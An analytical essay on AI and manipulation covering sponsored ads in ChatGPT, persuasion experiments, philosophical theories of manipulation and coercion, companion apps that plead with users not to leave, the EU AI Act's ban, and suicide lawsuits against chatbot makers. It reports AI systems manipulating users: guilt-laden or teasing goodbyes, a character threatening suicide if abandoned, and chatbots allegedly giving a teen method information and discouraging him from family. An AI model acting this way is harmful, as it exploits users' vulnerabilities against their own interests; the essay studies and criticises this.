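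OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year in August, and described ChatGPT to advertisers as a place "where decisions take shape".

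The ads are labelled and appear below ChatGPT's answer on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI states that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter its responses. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* calls this "answer independence". Free-plan users can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages per day.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, its ads are closer to what the book experiment's placement groups saw, where sponsored books only came first, than to what the persuasion groups saw. Sponsored placement moved few people in that experiment, but an effect of a few points is worth a lot to a company with more than a billion weekly users. Outsiders largely have to trust that the separation holds, because such a system is hard to audit without access to its instructions and logs.

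The separation also keeps ads from influencing the conversation, but the conversation still influences which ads appear. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that ad selection takes account of the current conversation and, if the user has personalisation switched on, her wider use of ChatGPT. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages, and the system then auctions the ad space.

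Other companies have put ads into AI products. Google began showing ads in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, in 2024 and extended them to desktop computers in 2025. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes a system in Microsoft's Copilot that looks for moments in a conversation when there is a commercial opportunity and an ad is unlikely to annoy the user, then chooses which ads to show. In a 20-day trial, the system increased ad coverage by 74% and raised revenue by 22% on the standard advertising measure. Neither figure measures whether users were glad to have what they bought.

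Future advertising may be closer to the persuasion experiments. The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that in September OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as looking for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. An agent that works for a business will probably argue for its products, as a salesperson does. OpenAI could then keep its promise about ChatGPT's own answers while a business's agent persuaded users in the same app.

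### If the label is there and the influence still works

In the book experiment, the models used much the same tactics with a "Sponsored" label as without it, and the label barely reduced their effect. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which seems to imply that the label makes the assistant honest, because the shopper now knows that somebody paid. It would be strange if the label alone stopped the same sentences from being manipulative.

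Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum have a good reply. They count an influence as hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of how it affects her decision. The label discloses the payment, but not that the assistant is making the other four books sound dull. To discover this, the shopper would need to see how an unpaid assistant describes the same books. On this reading, the labelled assistant still manipulates her, and a company can't avoid the accusation of manipulation just by labelling products.

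The theory has more difficulty with people who do know the method. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants still moved by 6.3 points after reading the chatbot's instructions, and on the hidden-influence account this remaining effect was not manipulation. That is plausible here, because the chatbot was instructed to use facts and evidence, and a fact is still a reason when it comes from someone with an agenda. The same verdict is less plausible if an assistant nags the shopper about the sponsored novel until she gives in. Defenders of the theory can call this pressure instead of manipulation, but she will probably object to it as she would to manipulation, because the assistant got her to agree without giving her a good reason.

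### If the sponsored product suits the buyer

Noggle proposes instead that manipulating someone means getting her to make a mistake, such as believing something false or giving a consideration too much weight. On this theory, a label matters only if it prevents the mistake. The theory fits the sponsored flight well, since a traveller who pays double for no benefit has clearly made a mistake. It seems to fit the novel less well, because the promoted book may be just what the shopper wanted.

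But a person can make a mistake in reaching a decision that turns out well. Suppose she passes over another novel because the assistant called it slow, although it is no slower than the promoted one. She has misjudged it, even if she enjoys the book she bought. Noggle's theory can count this as manipulation. Now suppose the assistant's only argument is that the promoted novel is set in Naples, like the last book she enjoyed. If this is true and matters to her, she has made no mistake, so on this theory nobody has manipulated her, even if the assistant mentioned Naples only because the publisher paid. This seems right, since a bookseller who earns more on some books than on others can still give good advice.

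The case is harder if the assistant makes only true statements but gives reasons for just one of the five books. The shopper may assume that the assistant recommends this book most warmly because it suits her best. This belief is false, and the operator profits from it. Levy's defence of nudges as implicit recommendations doesn't help here, because the sponsor paid for the recommendation. The label gives her enough information to avoid the mistake, but the experiment suggests that few shoppers use it.

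Anne Barnhill has a similar theory, but adds the condition that the lapse is typically or probably against the person's interests. This condition would excuse more sponsored sales, perhaps including the one in which the shopper wrongly thought the other novel was slow. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the assistant would have recommended the promoted book as warmly if it had suited the shopper less well. She got a good book by luck, and an operator deserves little credit for a benefit it didn't consider when choosing what to promote. She could complain about the operator's carelessness even if the purchase did her no harm.

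### An assistant with no sponsor

Without a sponsor, the assistant would no longer have that conflict of interest, but it would still steer its users. In a 2024 paper, Sunstein defends "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose products in line with their own ends. He argues that consumers often lack information and sometimes make choices that leave their future selves worse off, for example by focusing too much on a low purchase price.

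Suppose one refrigerator costs €400 and uses €90 of electricity a year, while another costs €550 and uses €50. Over ten years, the first costs €1,300 and the second €1,050. Someone who looks only at the price tag buys the first. A choice engine could show her both totals, or just put the second refrigerator at the top. If she wants to spend as little as possible over ten years, the engine has corrected a mistake, which is the opposite of manipulation on Noggle's account. But if she is moving abroad in a year and will leave the refrigerator behind, the first is cheaper, at €490 against €600, and an engine with that information would recommend the first.

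An ordinary nudge can't adapt in this way. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, cites a study of warning labels on sugary drinks. The labels had little effect on people with poor self-control, who had the most to gain, and more effect on people without this problem, who disliked them. Sunstein thinks AI could reduce such failures by personalising its help. He wants people to stay free to ignore that help, and warns that self-interested companies could use the same systems to exploit the biases those systems are meant to correct.

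Sunstein also warns that the systems may have biases of their own. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in AI agents that shop for users. In the study, 3,600 simulated agents, built on six models, shopped in an imitation online grocery store. Both preselected products and social influence cues affected what they bought. Making the agents reason more before choosing weakened the effect of preselection but strengthened that of social influence. A user who delegates her shopping to escape nudges may therefore be relying on an agent that shops can also nudge.

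Koralus objects even to well-meant steering if AI does it on a large scale, partly because it weakens accountability. Everyone in a country can see the same warning on a bottle of lemonade and argue about whether it should be there. But if assistants steer each person differently, people have no common experience to discuss, and a general notice that an assistant "may contain nudges" would be as useless as a cookie banner. So personalisation, Sunstein's main remedy for badly aimed nudges, makes it harder to meet his own demand that governments be transparent about nudging.

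Another argument against nudging is that it can limit learning. In science and in markets, many people make their own decisions, see what happens and adjust, so errors come to light without anyone being in charge. A nudge relies on somebody's model of how the world works. Koralus points out that employees once received final-salary pensions without having to plan, which probably left them less prepared when such pensions disappeared. Automatic enrolment may suit today's conditions but create the same problem later. If AI systems steered decisions in every area of life, the result would be what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". People would have fewer chances to discover that the model behind the advice was wrong, or to find out what they value, which they partly learn by making decisions.

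He doesn't want people to do without AI, because too many choices can also overwhelm them. He proposes that AI should ask questions and support open-ended inquiry, as Socrates did, so that users reach their own judgements. If a shopper asked about refrigerators, the assistant might reply, "How long do you expect to keep it?" She could then work out the costs herself, and would know how to do so next time.

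But questions can steer too. An assistant that asks how much she cares about an ice dispenser makes ice dispensers seem important, and a manufacturer might well pay for that question. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* investigates this possibility, though only with synthetic data. Werner and colleagues' assistant also asked people about their preferences while steering them. So an assistant that asks questions needs to be as independent of sponsors as one that recommends products. Asking questions also takes more of the user's time, which many people would resent when buying a refrigerator.

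Koralus's warnings about scale are largely predictions, and he has no measurements of how AI advice affects people's ability to learn. The warnings apply best to systems under central control. A shopper who can choose among several choice engines and tell hers what she wants is more like someone hiring an adviser than a citizen whom the government is nudging. Koralus could answer that many engines may be alike because they were trained on similar data. Companies already offer to help businesses appear in ChatGPT's answers, and such work is easier if every engine uses the same criteria.

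The disagreement depends partly on what the user has left open. If she already knows that she wants a cheap refrigerator, Sunstein's engine helps her find one, and she loses very little by not working through the figures herself. If she is deciding whether to leave the city or have a child, she has no settled goals for the engine to serve, and its ranking may help to create them. Asking her questions is then worth the extra time. A system that handled such decisions the same way it handles refrigerators would deserve Koralus's criticism, even if no one had paid it to favour an answer.

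### A market in intentions

In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn forecast a market in what people plan to do. The attention economy sells advertisers a chance to be seen. In the intention economy, AI systems would use conversations to learn or predict what a user will want, companies would sell access to this information, and the systems would influence her plans for whoever paid. Chaudhary and Penn expect this to extend from choosing a hotel to choosing a political candidate. Doc Searls used the same term in 2012 for a friendlier idea, in which customers announce what they want to buy and sellers compete to provide it.

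There is good evidence for part of the forecast. OpenAI's system interprets what a user is after and auctions ad space on that basis. Search engines have long done something similar by selling ads next to searches that express an intention quite clearly, such as "cheap flights to Rome". A conversation reveals more, including plans that are still vague. But advertisers in ChatGPT are buying a place below the answer, not the user's plan or the power to change it.

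The claim that companies will sell influence over the plans themselves has less support. The book experiment shows that current models can persuade people if an operator tells them to, at least for cheap products. But OpenAI denies that advertisers can affect ChatGPT's answers, and the experiments don't show that any company has sold such influence. They tested only whether an assistant could change which product people chose. Werner and colleagues describe a more ambitious case. A user is planning a weekend near home, and the chatbot dwells on the unpredictable weather, mentions sunnier places a short flight away, and sends her to a partner travel agency. This would change her distal intention as well as the details of her plan, and create a sale that would not otherwise have happened.

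The closest thing to a test of this forecast went against it. Salvi and colleagues predicted that people who chatted with an assistant would be more likely to keep their book instead of taking the dollar, but they were no more likely to do so. The assistants changed which book people picked without making them want a book more. The test was limited, though, because it used a single conversation of a few minutes, and the forecast is about assistants that people use every day.

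## A companion app that presses its user to stay

Many people talk every day to AI companion apps that offer friendship or romance. The companies that run these apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they usually gain when a user stays longer. Suppose a woman with an early train to catch intends to stop chatting at ten. When she tells her companion at ten that she is going to bed, it replies that it will be lonely without her, or that it was just about to tell her something. She can close the app whenever she likes, but she stays until half past ten.

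The shopper had not yet chosen a novel when the assistant began to praise one, but this user has already decided what to do and said so. The companion may therefore have changed her intention or only gotten her to act against it.

### What companions answer to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it rose above half among some of the longest conversations. The users who announce they are leaving therefore tend to be the most engaged.

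The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye. Two of the researchers then classified the app's reply. Of 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 374 used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' wellbeing, produced no such reply in 200 attempts. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) quotes De Freitas as saying the number of manipulative replies was "much, much larger" than the team had anticipated.

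The count depends on what one calls manipulation. The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which hosts also say to departing guests out of courtesy. Some replies may also be part of a story. On three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character such as a jealous vampire may beg a user to stay because the role calls for it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers' instructions, training or something else produced the replies, so the audit doesn't show whether anyone planned them.

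Companies do plan their interfaces. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five widely used companion apps and found that all of them used "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. One app, HiWaifu, showed a pop-up suggesting similar characters to talk to whenever the user closed a chat.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies keep people in a conversation. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics from the audit, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read one such exchange and rated on a 100-point scale how inclined they would be to quit the app.

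| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Inclination to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretended physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise at leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the plain farewell did. The "up to 14×" rise in engagement reported in the abstract is the increase in messages after the hint. It is so large because people who got a plain farewell sent almost none. The hint added 82 seconds to the time people stayed.

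Participants also rated their curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment. Curiosity helped explain why the hint kept them in the chat. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each tactic, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry replies are quick to write. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote again after the companion's reply. Three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving. One wrote to the needy companion, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". About 43% of the 250 answered politely, 30% were curious and 15% objected.

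In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship. Appeals to guilt might depend on one, and a single session with a new companion is a poor test of them.

The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the plain farewell closed the conversation, whereas the other replies mostly left something to answer. A harmless question about the time of her train might also have kept a participant typing. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and probably few of them had their own reason to leave. A user who did might resist better, but she might also find it harder to leave a companion she had been talking to for months.

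Interviews with people in longer relationships suggest that companions can affect bigger decisions than when to go to bed. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had dated a companion. One had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Another wanted to leave the app Kindroid but couldn't keep to his decision. He blamed the characters' waving hands and moving faces, not anything they had said. Interviews with 16 volunteers can't show how common such experiences are, or what these two would have done if their companions had been less lifelike or had wished them well.

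### Whether "I will be sad if you go" is a threat

To coerce its user, the companion must threaten her with something. In *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick separated threats from offers by comparing each proposal with a baseline, the normal and expected course of events. A robber who demands money makes refusing worse than the baseline, since his victim would otherwise have walked home unharmed. A shop that gives away a cup with every bag of coffee makes buying better than the baseline and leaves not buying as it was. On Nozick's account, a speaker coerces someone only if he threatens her to get her to do something and she does it at least partly to avoid what he threatens.

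"Expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with the usual morning, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat one another. Nozick suggests using the baseline that the slave would prefer, which makes it a threat.

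When a friend says "I will be sad if you go," it is usually not a threat. He would be sad whether or not he said so, and he doesn't make himself sad to get the other person to stay. Nozick would call this a warning. From a companion app the sentence is probably false, since there is little reason to think that anything in the software is sad after the user closes the window. A false statement can still be a threat, as when a robber with a toy gun says he will shoot. But the robber is claiming that he will do something to his victim, and the app's sentence describes only a feeling. It may deceive the user about what will happen if she leaves, but it doesn't threaten her.

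A companion that makes a scene every night when its user tries to leave is a harder case. She comes to expect the scene, so leaving is no worse than she predicts. But she is entitled to leave without a scene, and by that standard the app makes leaving worse. If she stays to avoid the scene, the case has the structure of coercion, although the threat is very small. One of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed faced a more tangible consequence. When she argued with her companion, it would angrily block her until she won it back, and the messages this took used up her free allowance, so she had to pay for more.

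The hint is an offer, because a user who ignores it loses nothing she would otherwise have had, though the offer is empty if the app has nothing to tell her.

The clearest threat in the interviews came from a character on Character.AI that a user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel. When another user wanted to break up with it, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." The character says it would do something that makes leaving much worse than the baseline, and the function of saying so is to stop her. She said that it scared her a lot even though the character wasn't a real person. The relationship has since ended. If she left despite the threat, it didn't coerce her in Nozick's sense, which requires that the person give in.

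### Pressure short of coercion

Most of what companion apps do when a user says goodbye is therefore not coercion, but a plea that ignores her reason for leaving is hardly rational persuasion either. Several philosophers regard such pressure as manipulation. Joel Feinberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranked the ways of getting people to act by how much force they involve, from compulsion through coercion, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. He placed the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting her to act somewhere around manipulation or persuasion.

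On this spectrum, "stay a little longer?" is a request and the hint is an enticement. Repeated pleas that play on the user's guilt count as manipulation. The companion that pretended to grab participants by the arm only described compulsion, since the button for ending the conversation still worked.

A tactic's forcefulness doesn't predict how well it works. The hint is one of the gentler tactics, yet it kept people longest and left readers no more inclined to quit the app than a plain farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues point out that this makes it especially tempting to companies.

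Michael Kligman and Charles Culver count incentives as coercive when they are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. The companion's pleas are much weaker than that, because one can reasonably expect a person with an early train to close an app. Kligman and Culver call pressure manipulative when someone stops trying in good faith to convince the other person and instead deliberately plays on whatever motives he thinks he can exploit in her. Answering "I have an early train" with "I need you" fits the first half of this description. The second half is harder to establish, since it isn't clear that anyone chose the reply.

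The test of what any rational person could resist also ignores differences between users. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same empathic message may console one person and entrap another. A widower who talks to nobody else in the evening may find a plea to stay much harder to refuse than a student with friends in the next room. Joel Rudinow, who invented the man on the water tower, took such differences into account by holding that pressure is manipulative only if it targets a supposed weakness that would leave the person unable to resist.

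Rudinow's condition may be too strict for the participants who answered the companion politely, because they were able to leave. Politeness is also an odd thing to call a weakness, since among people it is usually a virtue. The sociologist Sherry Turkle thinks that people readily respond to anything that seems to need their care. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) illustrates her idea with the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from 1996 that died if its owner neglected it. Adults as well as children looked after these toys, even though they knew the toys were not alive.

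### Seeing the pressure and giving in

Users can see a needy message, which is a problem for theories that define manipulation as hidden influence. Readers in the last farewell study rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a plain farewell. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who recognised manipulative designs still reported being influenced by them. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a Danish man whose companion made pleas such as "Keep me anyway" when he tried to end the relationship. He knew that software had generated the words, but part of him felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay.

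A defender of the theory can reply that something else is hidden, namely the intention behind the influence. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and a companion does profess love while the company wants more of the user's time. But a user can understand the company's business model and still feel pressure to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a teenager who nags for a new phone makes his intention plain. Concealment may help an influence succeed, as the hint suggests, but pressure can work without it.

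Noggle defines manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake. On his theory, pressure works by getting someone to act from weakness of will, or akrasia, which means doing one thing while judging that another would be better. The user sees what the companion is doing and judges that she ought to go to bed. But its plea makes closing the window unpleasant now, so she stays to avoid the unpleasantness and loses sleep.

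The encyclopedia expresses doubt that this part of the theory is convincing, citing Shlomo Cohen. One reason for doubt is that giving in can be sensible. A parent who buys the phone after a month of nagging may judge correctly that peace is worth the price of the phone. The nagging worked, but the parent showed no weakness of will. The user may likewise decide to spend two minutes on a kind reply because a curt exit would leave her feeling rude all night.

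Cohen thinks no set of conditions covers every case of manipulation. He compares manipulating someone to operating a machine, and says some influences fit the comparison better than others. A needy goodbye fits it fairly well, because it triggers a response that most people have. It would fit better if the user couldn't see what was happening.

### Leaving at half past ten

The app's records would show only that the woman with the early train said goodbye at ten and left thirty minutes later. (This is far longer than in the experiments, which allowed at most ten extra minutes.) At least three things could have happened in that half hour.

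She may have changed her intention. The companion hints at a story, and she decides that it is worth ten minutes. At ten past it mentions another story, and she decides to stay again. If asked at a quarter past what she was going to do, she would say she was staying for the end of this one. New intentions have replaced her intention to leave at ten. If the companion produces a new hint each time she tries to leave, it meets the working definition of directing an intention.

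Whether this is weakness of will depends on what the term means. If it means akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, she may not be weak-willed, since she may think at each point that the story is worth hearing. But the philosopher Richard Holton understands weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily. She had resolved to stop at ten because she knew she would be tempted to go on, so on his view she can be weak-willed even if she never acts against her judgement.

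In a second version she never decides to stay. She writes that she has to go, the companion answers that it is afraid of being alone, and she promises to be back tomorrow. Six five-minute exchanges like this keep her there until half past ten. She intends every reply, but as a way of leaving kindly, and if asked at a quarter past ten she would say that she was just going. The companion has influenced what she writes and when she gets to sleep without giving her an intention to stay. The same may be true of the three-quarters of participants who kept writing while repeating that they were leaving. Counting minutes in the app would not distinguish them from people who had changed their minds.

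In a third version, she has run out of polite things to say by ten past and thinks she should close the app, but she keeps chatting. This is the akratic case that Noggle describes. An intention normally controls what a person does, so someone who types for another twenty minutes can hardly intend to leave *now*. She still has the distal intention to get enough sleep before her train, but her proximal intentions are to send the next message, and then the one after that. She therefore acts against her distal intention, while the companion presses her at the proximal level.

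Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully, and the same could apply to the end of an evening. If the companion had wished her goodnight, the woman would probably have been in bed soon after ten in all three versions. In the first, she might have been sorry to miss the story if the companion really had a good one to tell.

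## Two legal tests: the European ban on manipulative AI and the American chatbot suits

Unlike a philosopher, a regulator or court often has to decide whether a companion app that pleads with its user is manipulating her, because a fine or a family's damages may depend on the answer. The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI, and its test centres on how the system affected a person's ability to decide. American families who have sued chatbot companies over a death rely mostly on older law about negligence and defective products, and the dispute in those cases is largely about whose act caused the harm.

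### What the European ban requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system when all of the following hold:

- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
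- They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission reads these conditions. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Partly for this reason, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

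The Act doesn't define any of the three kinds of technique. The European Commission says subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness. Its examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice and "misdirection", which draws attention to some content so that a person misses other content. An assistant that praises a sponsored novel and says little about the other four does something similar. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, for example by using someone's personal data to write messages that play on her weaknesses. People may notice such a technique and still be unable to resist it, so the ban can cover pressure as well as hidden influence.

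The European Commission reads "purposefully" to include systems that learned manipulation from their training data or from users' feedback, even if no person intended it, as the chat models that talked simulated users out of their trips did. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the company has taken suitable precautions against harm. The same distinction between an aim and a by-product arose with feeds, and a regulator may find it just as hard to draw here.

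The condition about objective or effect is easier to meet, since either is enough. A company can therefore break the ban without having wanted to change anyone's behaviour, if its system can distort that behaviour.

The condition about impaired decisions is stricter. According to the European Commission, the technique must substantially reduce people's ability to decide for themselves. To make an informed decision, they must understand their options, their risks and benefits, and "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour". Hardly any users of a feed know how it might affect their behaviour, so a literal reading would make nearly every decision on a feed uninformed even before the company used any technique. It makes more sense to compare what people understood with what they would have understood without the technique.

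Here the European Commission borrows from EU consumer law, under which authorities assess how a practice would affect an average consumer. Under that law, even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it deceptively. Authorities would normally consider the average member of the affected group, but when a system tailors its influence to each person, the Commission lets them consider a particular individual instead. This matters for systems like the simulated therapist that gave bad advice only to vulnerable users, because a test based on the average user could miss that advice.

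The next condition, a legal version of dependence, is that the person must take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission accepts a plausible causal link, with sufficient signs that the technique is likely to have this effect or capable of having it, even if the effect has not yet occurred. A regulator could therefore rely on an experiment like the one with sponsored books, which showed that persuasion changed many people's choices but did not identify those people.

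Most of the influences in the earlier cases would not meet the last condition, significant harm. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and the European Commission would weigh how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Brief and reversible effects count for less unless they occur often. Losing an hour's sleep to a companion app every night for a year might qualify, particularly if the user was a child, but one late night would not. The company must also have been able to foresee the harm. For example, the Commission says the ban does not cover a user's depression when it is caused by events in her own life that the company knows nothing about.

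### Where lawful persuasion ends

The European Commission excludes lawful persuasion from the ban on manipulative AI. It describes such persuasion as accurate, open about its aims, and supportive of people's ability to weigh what they hear. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reasons. Manipulation is mostly covert, exploits weaknesses, and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent can stop a technique from counting as manipulative. For example, a language course that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if the learners know about them and freely agree.

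Under *Recital 29* in the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. This doesn't help much in hard cases, because consumer law already forbids misleading and aggressive practices, and somebody still has to decide whether a given advertisement is misleading or aggressive.

The Commission's contrast also combines features that don't always occur together, so it is most useful as a list of warning signs. A bookseller's advice can be honest even if she profits from it. The psychiatrist knew exactly what the man from the water tower was doing and had good reasons to give in and admit him, but he hardly respected her choice.

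### Two health chatbots

Two of the European Commission's examples show which condition matters most. The Commission permits a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It forbids a wellbeing chatbot that a company built to support healthy habits but that exploits the vulnerabilities of certain users and leads them to exercise to excess, without rest or water. The Commission discusses only some of the conditions for each example, so the remaining entries below are based on its general explanations.

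| Condition | Chatbot against smoking | Wellbeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal messages | Exploits individual vulnerabilities |
| Objective or effect | Designed to change habits | Harmful effect, though the company meant well |
| Impaired decision | Probably, since users can't weigh a message they don't perceive | Yes, on the Commission's description |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Some users would have kept smoking | Some users would have rested |
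| Significant harm | No, only temporary discomfort | Yes, such as a heart attack |

Only the harm clearly separates the two. So the EU has not banned manipulation as such, and under this article a company may influence people covertly if the influence does them good. Renzo would still object to the anti-smoking chatbot, as he objects to Irving's well-meant manipulation of Tonya, because it imposes someone else's end on the user. A legislator can answer that fines this large should be reserved for serious harm. But the harm condition also lets an authority close many cases without deciding the question that divides philosophers.

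The doubtful part of the forbidden example is whether the chatbot impaired the user's decision. If a magazine printed the same dangerous training plan and a reader followed it, few people would say that the magazine had impaired her ability to decide, only that it had given her bad advice. The chatbot differs only if it used something it found in the user, such as shame about her weight, to make her ignore her exhaustion. An authority would need evidence of that from the conversation, and a hospital record would not provide it.

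The sponsored novel meets the early conditions fairly well but fails the harm condition, because buying the wrong crime novel does no significant harm. But the European Commission notes that consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so a shopper misled into a small purchase might have a claim under that law.

### Enforcement, and the rules still to come

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the bans began to apply, reports that no authority had announced any action under them. It gives 2 August 2025 as the date the bans became enforceable, whereas the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 and adds that in May member states were still designating the responsible authorities. The dates differ because the Act's provisions on penalties began to apply a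 year before those on market surveillance, which give authorities the power to investigate. An authority that got these powers in August 2026 would have had to work very quickly to impose a fine by December.

Enforcement will also be divided among many bodies. Under an Irish bill that the Future of Privacy Forum describes, the central bank would enforce the bans in financial services, the media regulator would handle some cases on online platforms, and the data protection authority would handle others. A companion app that advertises loans could fall under all three. When the Commission asked member states whether the list of banned practices needed changing, most said no, mainly because they had no experience applying it.

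The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill gaps in consumer law. In 2024 the European Commission reviewed its three main consumer directives and concluded that they were still needed but dealt poorly with practices such as dark patterns. *Algorithmic choice architecture reinforced by influencer messaging* (Słotwiński, 2026) reports that by spring 2026 the Commission had not published a proposal but planned to do so in the fourth quarter. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes years.

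Part of the difficulty is that the older rules assume consumers will decide well if companies give them accurate information. The experiments with labelled books and biased writing assistants give reason to doubt this. Słotwiński distinguishes dark patterns, which mislead a user at a particular point, such as a cancellation page, from hypernudging, which keeps rearranging everything she sees. The EU's Digital Services Act already bans deceptive interfaces on online platforms, except where consumer or data protection law applies. An inspector can take a screenshot of a misleading button, but would need a long record of a feed to find out where it had been steering someone.

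### Two deaths and the companies' defences

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at 14, after months of conversations with the app's characters. Garcia alleged that the company designed the characters to seem like real people, and that her son became dependent on one that drew him into a romantic and sexual relationship. According to the complaint, the character asked him to "come home" to it in their last exchange. In an earlier conversation that The New York Times published, the same character had told him not to hurt himself.

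The company argued that the American constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech, as it protects films and video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the app's output was speech. She also let Garcia's claims treat the app as a product where they concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and with families in several other states. They did not publish the terms, and no jury decided what had caused the death of Garcia's son.

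Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16, after confiding in ChatGPT for months. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from turning to his family and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages but did not end the conversations. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of deliberately weakening its safeguards to keep users engaged.

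In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. It said that he had been having suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its safety measures. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California courts that month. The Raine case was still pending in early 2026, and the court had not ruled on causation.

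### When another person's act breaks the chain

OpenAI's defence draws on an old idea about causation. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a free, informed and deliberate act normally breaks the chain between an earlier wrong and the harm. They give the example of a man who drops a lit cigarette in the bracken. If a breeze spreads the fire and the forest burns down, he caused the damage. But if the flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused the forest fire, even though it would not have happened without the cigarette.

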